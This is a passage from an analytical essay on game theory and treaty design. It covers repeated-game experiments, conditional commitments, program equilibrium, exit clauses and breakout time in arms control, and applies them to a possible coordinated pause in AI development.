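Meeting the condition on δ encourages cooperation but is far from sufficient for it. By the seventh game, 49 per cent of people cooperated in the first round when joint cooperation was an equilibrium, compared with 14 per cent when it was not. In an earlier experiment, reported in Dal Bó and Fréchette's *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, cooperation also fell to low levels with experience when it could not be an equilibrium. But some versions that met the condition also had very little cooperation. In one, the gain from cheating was the same as in the dilemma above, and a player who was cheated got the equivalent of −15 instead of 0. The chance of continuing was 75 per cent, well above the 50 per cent the theory requires.

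The size of that loss does not affect the condition for Grim, which compares only the payoffs of someone whose partner starts by cooperating, but it matters to people who are unsure about their partner. A stricter test therefore requires cooperating to be the better choice even when the partner is equally likely to play Grim or always cheat. The dilemma above passes if δ is at least 0.6, but with a loss of −15 it passes only if δ is at least 0.9. In the pooled data, 56 per cent of people cooperated in the seventh game when the dilemma passed this test, and 16 per cent when it failed. Most people did not cooperate when it passed only narrowly, and cooperation rates were high only when it passed by a wide margin.

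With δ = 0.9, lags of five and six rounds satisfy the theoretical condition but fail the stricter test, so two rivals who took that long to detect each other's breaches would probably race. This inference is indirect, because the experiments on imperfect information described in the survey made reports of the partner's behaviour less accurate but did not delay them.

Inaccurate reports did not always reduce cooperation. In an experiment by Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber (2012), each choice usually had a one in eight chance of changing into its opposite, and partners saw only the result. People still cooperated at least about as often as the survey's estimates would predict without such errors. They did this by being more patient, for example by waiting for two or three bad results before punishing, or by returning to cooperation later. But in an experiment by Masaki Aoyagi and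 Guillaume Fréchette (2009), cooperation fell as reports became less accurate. In a third experiment, where partners saw only whether a joint project had succeeded, cooperation was often hard to sustain to the end.

The evidence suggests that fear of losing future cooperation, more than kindness, keeps people from cheating. Three strategies account for most behaviour when choices are visible: always cheating, Grim, and tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. In an experiment by Ernesto Reuben and Sigrid Suetens (2012), people could choose differently depending on whether the round was the last, and they cheated more often when it was. The survey found no robust link between cooperation and altruism, risk aversion or intelligence where cooperation was an equilibrium. *Facing the Grim Truth*, a later experiment with robot opponents, did find that some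 people have a persistent bias towards cooperation, and describes the causes of behaviour in such games as still unclear.

Rivals in a serious race may resemble the beginners in the table, since they can't learn the game by playing it fifteen times, though they have more time and expert advice than a student in a laboratory. There may also be more than two of them. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, stresses that cooperation in large groups depends on what people can learn about one another and on which rewards and punishments are feasible. If one of five rivals cheats while the others hold back, the other four can race in response, but doing so punishes the innocent as well as the cheat.

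### Binding oneself only if the other side does too

When reciprocity is too weak, a side in a one-shot dilemma can commit to hold back if, and only if, the other side makes the same commitment. In an example from *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), a driver wants to cross several busy lanes, and another driver in one of them would make room only if the first could commit to moving on instead of staying in that lane.

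*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) illustrates the idea with a divorce. Each spouse can be cooperative or aggressive, with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, and can hire a lawyer to make the choice. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible lawyer cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. The table gives one spouse's payoff, using the numbers above.

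| This spouse | Other hires a flexible lawyer | Other hires a tough lawyer | Other has no lawyer, cooperates | Other has no lawyer, is aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hires a flexible lawyer | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Hires a tough lawyer | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Has no lawyer, cooperates | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Has no lawyer, is aggressive | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Hiring the flexible lawyer works at least as well as any other choice, whatever the other spouse does. If both hire one, each gets 3, and a spouse who switches to anything else gets at most 1. A spouse who simply promises to cooperate can end up with 0. The flexible lawyer exposes neither spouse to that risk, because the condition prevents either from being the only one bound. Neither spouse therefore needs to know which game the other is playing.

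Conditional commitments are easy to write badly. If both sides promise to match what the other does, the promises are consistent with both cooperating and both cheating, so they don't determine the outcome. If one side promises to match and the other promises to do the opposite, no outcome is consistent with both promises. Similarly, no pair of prices works if two shops each advertise a price $50 below the other's. Kalai and colleagues avoid this circularity by making each commitment depend on the other side's commitment instead of the resulting action. For example, each shop's advertisement would have to name a definite price for every possible text of the rival's advertisement.

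The paper proves that, with a rich enough set of conditional commitment devices, two players can reach any feasible payoffs that give each side at least what it could secure by itself. Each player remains free to make no commitment and play the original game privately. The paper describes the devices as mathematical constructs that may not be natural in real life, although contracts and price-matching offers work in a similar way.

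The theorem's generality is also a limitation, because it allows unequal outcomes as well as equal ones. In the dilemma above, the two sides could toss a coin to decide whether both hold back or A races alone. A would get 4 on average and B 1.5, which is still more than the 1 that B gets when both race. With suitable commitment devices, both this arrangement and an even split are equilibria. Conditional commitments can therefore replace a race with a dispute over terms, and two sides that insist on incompatible devices may still race. Conditional commitments may also harm outsiders. When every shop promises to match its competitors' prices, none gains by undercutting the others, and customers may pay the monopoly price.

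Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie showed that players who can make binding promises to pay each other before a game may still fail to reach an efficient outcome, because each chooses promises that benefit itself. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (Geffner, 2026) studies an informed party, such as a shopkeeper, who advises someone else on a decision. If both sides choose their payment promises simultaneously, their combined payoff can be lower than in any equilibrium without promises.

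### Programs that read each other

Software can make a conditional commitment exact. In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), two players each submit a computer program that chooses for them, and each program can read the other's text. Both players can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and cheats otherwise.

If both submit it, the texts match and each player gets 3. A player who submits anything else faces a program that cheats, and gets at most 1. Neither gains by changing programs, so joint cooperation is an equilibrium even though the players meet only once. Tennenholtz extends the construction to any number of players. Each program names the agreed actions and, for each player, the punishment the others will impose if that player's program differs. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, trace the basic idea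 to a 1988 article by J. V. Howard.

The rule is fragile because it compares the programs' text rather than their behaviour. If one programmer adds a blank line, the texts no longer match and both programs cheat, even though both players meant to cooperate. Researchers have since proposed less brittle programs, but any version requires each side to reveal how it will decide. Each side must also run the program it revealed and carry out its choice, and a state could publish a program for holding back and then ignore its output.

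Private information is another difficulty because a program's text may not reveal what its owner knows. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) extends the result of Kalai and colleagues to players with private information, but only for outcomes that give nobody a reason to misreport it. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* adds devices that disclose private information only under agreed conditions, and describes cases in which these devices achieve full cooperation but unconditional disclosure can't. For example, a side may be willing to reveal its strength only to a rival that has committed not to exploit that information.

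### Learning agents that negotiate

These results show that cooperative equilibria exist, but not that players would find them. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) tests whether self-interested learning programs can find them. It starts from the premise that the unconditional, one-sided commitments Renou studied can't produce joint cooperation in a one-shot dilemma.

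Each agent first proposes an action for itself. All the agents then see the proposals, and each decides whether to commit to the joint plan. Finally, if everyone has committed, the environment makes them carry out their proposals; otherwise, each chooses its action freely. Agents do not have to reveal their programs or what they would have done in other situations.

In the prisoner's dilemma, agents trained in this way learned to propose cooperation and commit to it almost every time, and to reject plans in which they would cooperate while the other cheated. When no joint commitment was in force, their probability of cooperating fell to zero, so the change in behaviour came from the binding plan and not from any reduced willingness to exploit an unbound partner. Agents that learned independently without a commitment device settled on mutual cheating.

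In another game, no single-round plan could benefit both agents, because one could gain 2 only if the other lost 1, and otherwise both got 0. When agents could commit to several rounds at once, they learned to take turns, which gives each an average of 0.5 per round. The method also worked in a game where 2, 3, 5 or 10 agents could contribute to a common fund or free-ride, and the agents accepted more than 99 per cent of joint plans. However, the training rule there penalised proposals that left any agent worse off than it would be acting independently. Real rivals would lack this help because they do not train each other to propose fair terms.

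The experiments are good evidence that agents can learn to use a perfect commitment device without being altruistic. But the environment enforced every plan without error, so the experiments don't show how to build such a device.

| Arrangement | What each side must observe | What someone must enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated play | The other side's past actions, soon after they happen | Nothing, because each side punishes breaches itself |
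| One side closes its option | That the option is gone, before it makes its own choice | The closure, on one side only |
| Flexible lawyers (Kalai and colleagues) | What kind of representative the other side has chosen | Each representative's instructions |
| Matching programs (Tennenholtz) | The full text of the other side's program | That the submitted programs run and their choices take effect |
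| Joint plan (Zhu and colleagues) | Every proposal, and whether everyone has committed | Everyone's part of the plan |

### How large and how fast a breach can be

Repeated play is the only arrangement in the table that leaves every option open. It works best when a single breach gains little and the other side notices quickly, though strength in one condition can partly make up for weakness in the other. With δ = 0.9 and a response after one round, restraint is an equilibrium even if the payoff from cheating alone rises from 5 to as much as 21 per round. That limit falls to about 11.5 if the response takes two rounds, and to about 5.3 if it takes six. Faster verification can therefore sometimes replace a commitment by making a breach unprofitable, though still possible.

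No threat of later punishment works if one undetected breach decides the contest. Suppose a successful breach is worth 100 and ends the game. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, holding back for ever is worth 30, so a side that expects to succeed will cheat. If the other side notices in time to match the breach, both race for ever and each gets payoffs worth 10. Cheating is then unprofitable only if the chance of being noticed in time is at least seven in nine, or about 78 per cent.

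If verification can't reach that level, the rivals need to remove whatever makes a breach quick or decisive. In a dilemma, neither side can safely do this alone, because the other would then race unopposed. Each side's commitment therefore has to bind it only if the other is bound too. The commitments also have to prevent or slow a breach, because a fine or lawsuit that arrives after one side has won is too late to deter it. How long they delay a breach depends on how long a cheater would need to rebuild what it gave up.

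## The cost of lost flexibility and the design of exit clauses

The more firmly a commitment holds, the more a party loses if the commitment was a mistake. Economists have studied this loss mostly in decisions about land and investment, where there is no opponent to influence. Their results show what a party gives up by binding itself, and therefore what an exit clause could preserve.

### The value of deciding later

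In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) analysed the irreversible development of wild land. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) considered a similar problem, a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests.

Suppose an authority can clear a forest now, or keep it and decide again in ten years. Clearing it now brings in 8 over the first decade. After that, the cleared land is equally likely to be worth 10 more or 20 less than the forest, and the authority will learn which by the end of the decade.

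An authority that works with averages clears the forest now. In the later period the cleared land will be worth 5 less than the forest on average, so clearing now is worth 8 − 5 = 3, while keeping the forest for good is worth 0.

The mistake is to treat keeping the forest now as keeping it for good. If the authority waits, it can still clear the land in ten years if that proves better. This gains it 10 half the time, so waiting is worth 5, which is more than 3. The difference between this 5 and the 0 in the first calculation is what Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value. Clearing the forest now needs no such correction, because the authority can't use what it learns once the trees are gone. Henry proved more generally that people who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind risk.

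OECD guidance lists three conditions for this value: uncertainty, irreversibility and the chance to learn more. If the authority could replant the forest at no cost, or would never find out what it was worth, it would have no reason to wait.

Even when all three conditions hold, waiting can be the wrong choice. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) concludes that a firm should make an irreversible investment only when the cost of deferring it exceeds the expected value of the information gained. In the forest example, waiting gives up 8 but avoids a loss of 20 half the time, which is worth 10 on average. If clearing brought in 12 in the first decade instead of 8, the authority should clear at once. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for flexibility holds more widely than economists had recognised, but that it can fail when people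 are very unwilling to shift benefits from one period to another.

Arrow and Fisher also assumed that the information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this independent learning. The assumption may not hold for AI. If researchers can find out whether a kind of model is dangerous only by building something like it, a pause that stops all such work brings little information, and the argument for waiting is much weaker.

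A party to an agreement has to weigh the value of flexibility against its partner's response, because the partner, unlike a forest managed by an authority, reacts to the options that the other side keeps.

### A pause that might be wrong

Suppose a developer is considering a joint pause with a rival. It thinks the pause will prove right with probability 0.8, which would be worth 10 to it. With probability 0.2 the pause will prove wrong, perhaps because the danger was much smaller than it seemed. If nobody can then lift the pause, the developer loses 20. A binding pause that secures the rival's participation is worth

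0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.

Without a credible commitment there is no deal, and the developer gets 0. It therefore gains by binding itself, even though it knows it may regret doing so. If e is the chance that the pause is a mistake, binding is worth 10 − 30e, so the developer gains only if e is below one third.

Adding an exit clause would let the developer lift the pause without loss if it proves wrong. The pause would then be worth 8 instead of 4, provided the rival still joins. The rival may refuse, because it can't be sure the developer will use the clause only for good reasons. If the rival joins with probability t, the pause is worth 8t, which is more than the binding version's 4 when t is above 0.5.

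The extra 4 is the option value of the exit clause, and it has the same source as the 5 in the forest example. But the clause also risks losing the rival, which means a loss of 8(1 − t). Whether the gain outweighs this loss depends on the chance of error.

| Chance that the pause is wrong | Binding pause is worth | Pause with exit clause is worth | Exit clause is better if the rival joins with probability above |
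|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.5 | 9.5t | 89% |
| 10% | 7 | 9t | 78% |
| 20% | 4 | 8t | 50% |
| 30% | 1 | 7t | 14% |
| 40% | −2 | 6t | 0% |

A developer that is nearly sure of its judgement should bind itself without an exit clause unless the rival is almost certain to accept one. If it is unsure, it should insist on the clause even if the rival will probably walk away. An overconfident developer that puts its chance of error at 5 per cent when it is really 40 per cent will therefore choose a binding pause that it should have refused.

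The example also assumes that the developer discovers every mistake in time. If it discovers only half of them, the pause with an exit clause is worth 6t, and the rival must join with probability above two-thirds.

The rival's main worry is that the developer will leave to get ahead while the pause is still justified. Suppose that doing so would gain the developer 4. A charge of 5 for leaving would make this unprofitable, but the developer would still pay it to escape a loss of 20. The charge lowers the value of the pause from 8t to 7t, where t is the rival's chance of joining. If it also raises that chance from 0.4 to 0.7, the value rises from 3.2 to 4.9, which is better than a binding pause. Any charge between 4 and 20 would deter the developer from leaving to get ahead but still let it leave to escape the loss, though a higher charge makes that justified exit more expensive.

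### Escape clauses with a price

Trade agreements use escape clauses, which let a country temporarily suspend its obligations without breaking or leaving the agreement. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, modelled two governments in a repeated prisoner's dilemma over trade barriers. In each period, political pressure from domestic firms, which neither government can predict, changes how much a government would gain by raising its barriers.

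The dilemma from the previous section shows what a player can lose by giving up flexibility. Cheating normally gains 2, and with a discount factor of 0.9, future cooperation is worth 18 more than permanent conflict. Suppose a political shock occasionally raises the gain from cheating to 25 while, for simplicity, the value of future cooperation stays at 18.

| Price of using the escape clause | Normal period (cheating gains 2) | Shock (cheating gains 25) |
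|---|---|---|
| No clause | Keeps the agreement | Breaks it for good |
| 1 | Pays and escapes | Pays and escapes |
| 10 | Keeps the agreement | Pays, escapes and returns |
| 20 | Keeps the agreement | Breaks it for good |

If the penalty for using the clause is 1, both governments would use it all the time, making the agreement nearly worthless. If it is 20, the penalty is worse than losing the other side's cooperation, so neither government would use the clause. Rosendorff and Milner prove that when the penalty is too high, the agreement will eventually break down unless governments care enough about the future to keep cooperating through even the largest shock. The workable penalty also falls as governments care less about the future.

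A government pays to use an escape clause because the other side would otherwise treat its escape as a breach. No court therefore has to collect the payment, and the international body only has to check that the government has paid and tell the other governments.

Escape clauses may also make an agreement easier to reach. James Fearon argued in 1998 that states bargain harder over an agreement's terms when they expect it to last, because they will have to live with those terms for longer. Rosendorff and Milner reply that an escape clause makes the initial division of the gains less final. Each side also knows that it may be the one that needs the clause later.

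The evidence comes mainly from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that governed world trade before the World Trade Organization. A country that used GATT's main escape clause had to compensate the exporters it hurt or accept retaliation. Countries invoked it only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They invoked the less demanding rules against dumping, meaning exports sold at unfairly low prices, more than 2,000 times from 1970 onward. Negotiators later made the main clause easier to use by suspending the right to retaliate for the first three years of each use.

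These figures fit the claim that governments more often use exits that carry smaller penalties, but they do not isolate the effect of the penalty, because the main escape clause also required stronger proof of injury. Wendy Hansen and Thomas Prusa found a similar pattern in figures for the United States. They argued that firms avoided the escape clause because their petitions were less likely to succeed. Rosendorff and Milner answer that petitions failed because the government faced a penalty for granting them. They leave a systematic test of their model to later research.

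Unlike many trade agreements, most arms control treaties that Rosendorff and Milner discuss have no clause for temporary escape. They found none in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces or most of the agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, although some of these allow withdrawal after notice. They suggest that arms control exposes leaders to fewer domestic shocks than trade does. Another explanation is that a temporary breach does more lasting damage in arms control. A country can remove a tariff after a year and compensate its partners, but it can't make a rival safe again after using that year to build a decisive weapon. Rosendorff and Milner's model assumes that cooperation can resume after an escape, so it applies to an AI pause only if a short period of unrestricted training would not decide the race.

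### Agreements that expire or come up for renewal

A party can also bind itself tightly for a limited time. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, Koremenos (2005) treats a treaty's duration as insurance against events the parties can't control. Her model predicts that states will choose a finite duration more often when they face more uncertainty and dislike risk more, and less often when such a limit is burdensome. A random sample of agreements strongly supported these predictions.

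Koremenos (2016), in *The Continent of International Law*, reports that the typical agreement in a random sample of 234 has a finite term, as do just over half of environmental agreements and more than 80 per cent of economic agreements. She notes that this pattern seems to contradict the common view that states gain credibility by tying their hands. But a state can still bind itself firmly for five years, which may be long enough to get what it wants from its partner.

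In the pause example, suppose the loss of 20 from a mistaken pause builds up evenly over twenty years. If the pause lapses after five years unless both sides renew it, the loss from a mistake is 5 instead of 20. The pause is then worth 7 if the rival joins and both sides renew it whenever it is right. Either side can let it end without accusing the other of anything or claiming an emergency.

But a fixed term brings back the problem of a known final round. The prospect of renewal reduces the incentive to race early, because a side caught preparing to race may lose the next term. Rosendorff and Milner think renegotiating a whole agreement is much costlier and less likely to succeed than using an escape clause.

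Another design has no end date but requires a party to give notice before leaving. *Contracting on Time* (2005) models two trading partners who must make investments that depend on their relationship. In the model, they can invest efficiently under either a series of fixed-term contracts that they keep renegotiating or a perpetual contract that either partner can end with advance notice. The perpetual contract has no known last round unless someone gives notice.

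*Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues that uncertainty affects the duration states choose for a treaty, but that the laws and institutions already in place when they negotiate also strongly influence it. A finite term in a treaty is therefore weak evidence that the states that negotiated it calculated the value of flexibility.

### How often states leave treaties

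An exit clause would be worth little to the other side if states used it whenever an obligation became inconvenient. In *Exiting Treaties*, Helfer (2005) counted 1,547 denunciations and withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, and concluded that leaving is infrequent but much more common than lawyers had assumed.

In *Damaged Relations*, Schmidt counts 572 unilateral exits and 74,255 ratifications across 2,579 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2010. That is fewer than one exit for every hundred ratifications. His count of exits is much lower than Helfer's, probably because the two datasets define exit differently.

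The low rate is less reassuring for agreements like an AI pause, where a member might gain a great deal by leaving first. Many of the treaties it covers require little of their members, and nobody has much reason to leave them.

Helfer finds that most exit clauses impose few conditions. The most common kind requires only advance notice, sometimes with a minimum period of membership. Most states that leave do not have to give a reason, though arms control treaties more often require one. For example, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed a party to withdraw if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its "supreme interests". Each party made this judgement itself, so the clause required a public explanation but could not prevent withdrawal.

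Some clauses restrict exit when a state would most want to leave. A country that denounces one of the 1949 Geneva Conventions during a war remains bound until peace is concluded and the people the convention protects have gone home. A pause agreement could similarly bar a party from withdrawing while inspectors are investigating it.

Leaving out an exit clause does not reliably keep states in. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965 although the UN Charter has no exit clause, and the Soviet Union and eight of its allies had earlier left the World Health Organization, whose constitution also lacked one. They all later returned, and the organisations treated their absence as a temporary break in participation. In practice, a ban on exit makes leaving more awkward but does not remove the option.

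Helfer describes the same trade-off as in the pause example. Easy exit encourages more states to join and to accept deeper obligations, but it later tempts them to leave opportunistically and discourages their partners from investing in the agreement. An exit clause also gives a state bargaining power long after signing, because it can threaten to leave to win changes. The United States used this tactic with the International Labour Organization and with UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, leaving both and rejoining after pressing them to change.

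A state that leaves a treaty can lose cooperation even when there is no formal penalty for leaving. Schmidt compared how often a treaty's members and non-members ratified agreements with a state before and after it left the treaty. He used only the first exit from each treaty, 222 in all, because one exit makes others more likely. Members ratified 7.9 per cent fewer agreements with the departing state over the next seven years, while non-members showed no similar decline. Exits from security and economic treaties also reduced cooperation on other subjects.

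The comparison with non-members makes it less likely that a general change in the state's foreign policy explains the result. It can't fully rule out that relations with the other members were already getting worse for reasons that also led to the exit. In any case, a loss of 7.9 per cent is modest. It might deter a government from leaving a fisheries treaty on a whim, but probably not from seeking a decisive military advantage.

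The effect of a withdrawal depends on the number of members too. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that an international organisation usually survives the departure of one member, although it may not survive several. In a pause between two leading states, either can end it by leaving.

### Whose options, and for how long

A pause prevents the parties from building a more capable model this year. If the pause works, people in five years can still decide whether to build it, and they will know more when they do. In Arrow and Fisher's terms, building a model whose effects nobody can undo is like clearing the forest, while a pause that can be lifted is like keeping it.

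A pause on AI may be hard to lift. In an essay on restraining AI development, Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that some advocates of a pause set too high a standard for ending it, such as a formal proof that further development is safe. Delay also does harm, because people continue to die of conditions that advanced AI might cure, and humanity remains exposed to other catastrophes that it might help prevent.

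On Carlsmith's figures, the value of a pause depends on whose interests count. About 0.75 per cent of people die each year, and he puts the risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at roughly 0.1 per cent a year. Suppose safe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would remove both risks. Another year's pause is then worthwhile for people alive today only if it lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe by about 0.75 percentage points, while a reduction of about 0.1 points is enough if the aim is the survival of civilisation. Carlsmith gives great weight to future generations and concludes that several years of restraint would probably be worthwhile in a well-coordinated world. He contrasts this with a 2026 analysis by Nick Bostrom that counts only people now living and usually favours shorter delays.

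An agreement can bind later generations, who take no part in the bargaining and can't reward or threaten today's negotiators to secure an exit. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) provides an economic reason to protect them anyway. It derives an option value from uncertainty about what people will want in future, and finds that under certain conditions this has the same effect as giving future benefits more weight. But the argument applies to a technology that nobody can withdraw as well as to a ban that nobody can lift, because either would impose today's judgement on later generations.

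Keeping the option to pause can also require advance commitments, which Carlsmith calls "building the brakes". If governments wait for clear evidence of danger before they arrange inspections or find out who owns the necessary computers, they may have no means of stopping when the evidence arrives. He suggests that states could build approved data centres in places where other states could attack them if an agreement collapsed. Each state would give up some security now so that all of them could restrain AI development later.

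A pause in AI development that restricts only computing power becomes harder to maintain each year, because improved methods reduce the computing power needed for a given level of performance. Carlsmith cites an estimate that this requirement halves about every eight months. If that continued during a pause, a group outside the agreement with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. The improvements would probably slow if most developers stopped.

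### Keeping options open and acting together

These examples suggest that keeping options open conflicts directly with coordinating. Each side joins because it expects the other to keep to the agreement, and every exit one side retains gives the other a reason to doubt that it will. On this view, negotiators cannot both leave later decision-makers free and give them an agreement.

Coordination also creates options that no party has alone. Carlsmith points out that a single developer can slow down without losing its place only while its lead lasts. It can also drop out of the race, but the others will continue to create the danger. No developer can ensure by itself that nobody builds the dangerous model. If two parties both give up the option to race, they can gain the option to wait together, which people who come later may value more than either party's freedom to race.

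This reply is persuasive when the alternative is a race with irreversible results, because the race would also eliminate options. It is weaker when the parties hold the new option jointly but disagree about when to use it. Suppose two parties independently judge whether a pause is still right, and each is correct nine times in ten. They can let either party end the pause, or require both to agree to end it. An ended pause is worth 0, and the other payoffs are the same as before.

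| | Either party can end the pause | Both must agree to end it |
|---|---|---|
| A sound pause ends by mistake | 19% | 1% |
| A mistaken pause continues | 1% | 19% |
| Value if the pause is 20% likely to be wrong | 6.44 | 7.16 |
| Value if the pause is 50% likely to be wrong | 3.95 | 3.05 |

Requiring both parties to agree to end the pause is better if the chance that the pause is wrong is below one third, and letting either party end it is better if the chance is higher. This calculation assumes that both parties judge honestly, but a party that is behind in the race may block an end to the pause to catch up.

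Secrecy may also make a joint right to resume development hard to use, even when both sides believe that resuming would be safe. Before agreeing to let a state resume, its rivals would want to examine its safety case, which might reveal its most valuable technical methods. Carlsmith thinks that this could make permission to continue harder to organise between rival states than within one country, where companies can submit their secrets to a regulator that does not compete with them.

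If either side can leave without the other's consent, the length of notice matters most. Notice gives the other side time to respond, but this helps only if the departing side can't do much with that time. A year's notice offers little protection if a developer can secretly prepare to restart and then train a decisive model within days of leaving. It offers more if the developer must first spend two years replacing equipment it gave up, because the other side can see the exit coming and rebuild at the same pace.

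## Arms control by destroying or disabling capability

A state that only promises not to build missiles can start building them the day it changes its mind. If it has also destroyed the missiles it had, it can still break the promise, but it has to wait until it has replaced them. This delay is its rebuild time, which nuclear specialists usually call breakout time. Destruction usually removes an option only for that long, because the engineers still know how to build the weapon, but the other side can use the delay to respond.

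### When a breach comes too late

Let D be the time the other side takes to detect a breach, R the time it then needs for an effective response, and T the rebuild time. Cheating fails if

D + R < T.

Suppose inspectors notice a breach after 2 months, a response takes another 6, and the cheater needs 12 months to rebuild what it destroyed. The response takes effect after 8 months, 4 months before the cheater is ready. If the cheater had stored its equipment instead of destroying it and needed only 6 months, it would be ready 2 months before the response took effect. Better inspection would not solve this, because even if inspectors noticed the breach on the first day, the response would still take 6 months.

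Detection depends partly on luck, so a longer rebuild time gives inspectors more chances to find a breach. Suppose they have a 30 per cent chance of finding one in any month. If the response takes 6 months, they must find it at least 6 months before the cheater finishes rebuilding.

| Rebuild time | Months in which to find the breach | Chance of finding it in time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 6 | 88% |
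| 10 months | 4 | 76% |
| 8 months | 2 | 51% |
| 6 months | 0 | 0% |

In the earlier example, where a single breach decides the contest, restraint required a 78 per cent chance of timely detection. With these numbers, rebuilding must take about 11 months to give that chance.

The safety of an agreement also depends on how the victim responds to cheating. Sanctions or an air strike may stop the cheater before it finishes its weapon. If the victim instead builds the same weapon, and both sides need 12 months, starting two months late means finishing two months after the cheater. The agreement is then safe only if a two-month lead is worth little.

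### Missiles in Europe

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. They had destroyed 2,692 missiles by the deadline of 1 June 1991, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American, according to NATO. The Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* notes that the superpowers had never before agreed to eliminate an entire category of nuclear weapons or to use extensive on-site inspections.

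American inspectors watched the destruction of every Soviet missile, according to a history of the inspections published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). They saw the first, an SS-12, destroyed at Saryozek in Kazakhstan in August 1988. Another account on the FAS website says that in the treaty's first three years, American officials escorted 270 foreign inspection teams around US sites, and Soviet monitors kept a permanent watch at a plant in Magna, Utah.

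The treaty lasted 31 years. NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* recounts that by 2013 the United States had begun raising concerns that Russia was violating it, and that Russia made accusations of its own. The United States withdrew, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019. NATO blames Russia for developing and deploying a banned system.

The 1991 destruction had succeeded in removing the old missiles, since the dispute was over a new missile and not a hidden stock of old ones. But both countries still had missile engineers and factories, and the treaty allowed them to build similar missiles for ships and aircraft. Their right to inspect each other's sites had lapsed in 2001. Destroying the missiles gained each side several years, but after that the agreement again depended on verification and on each side's wish to keep it.

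### Iran's reactor and centrifuges

In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers, including the United States, to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. A nuclear weapon needs either plutonium, which comes from reactors, or highly enriched uranium, which Iran could make by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Negotiators used "breakout time" to mean the time Iran would need to get enough of either material for one weapon. Turning the material into a weapon would take additional time.

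In *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, recorded the steps Iran had taken by January 2016. Some were much harder to reverse than others.

| Capability | What Iran did | How Iran could regain it |
|---|---|---|
| Core vessel of the Arak reactor | Removed it and filled its openings with concrete | Build a new one |
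| One set of test centrifuges at Natanz | Took out the rotors and injected resin into the pipes | Replace the parts |
| Surplus centrifuges at Natanz | Stored them on site under IAEA monitoring | Reinstall them |
| Enriched uranium | Shipped out or diluted all but 300 kg | Enrich more |

The core mattered because the finished reactor could have produced enough plutonium for about two weapons a year, according to an estimate in the Arms Control Association's *The Nonproliferation Impact of Iran Nuclear Deal Implementation Day*. The same organisation's *The P5+1 and Iran Nuclear Deal Alert, January 21* reports that Iran cut the installed centrifuges at Natanz from over 16,000 to 5,060.

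In *The Historic Deal that Will Prevent Iran from Acquiring a Nuclear Weapon*, the White House put Iran's breakout time at two to three months before the deal and at least 12 months after it. If a response took six months, Iran could have broken out before the deal even if inspectors had noticed at once. After the deal, inspectors would have had half a year to notice, and they could ask for access to Natanz every day. Secretary of State John Kerry said that one shipment of more than 11 tonnes of uranium to Russia had by itself more than tripled the breakout time, according to The Iran Primer's *Progress on Enacting Nuclear Deal*. These figures come from a government defending the deal, but they suggest that removing material lengthened the breakout time at least as much as disabling machines did.

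The extra breakout time was temporary. The Office of Senator Manchin's *Overview of the Iran Deal* lists a ten-year limit on the type of centrifuge Iran could use for enrichment and a fifteen-year cap on its uranium. INSS (2017), an Israeli research institute, cites an estimate that breakout time would fall to four months starting in the deal's thirteenth year.

The deal did not last long enough to test that estimate. President Donald Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018 and restored sanctions, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. Iran began to exceed them the following year. The United States could reverse its concession almost immediately, since a president could restore sanctions by signing an order. Iran could not reuse the core it had filled with concrete, but it could reinstall centrifuges and enrich uranium again. By June 2025 it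 had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The deal's limit was 3.67 per cent, and a bomb needs about 90 per cent.

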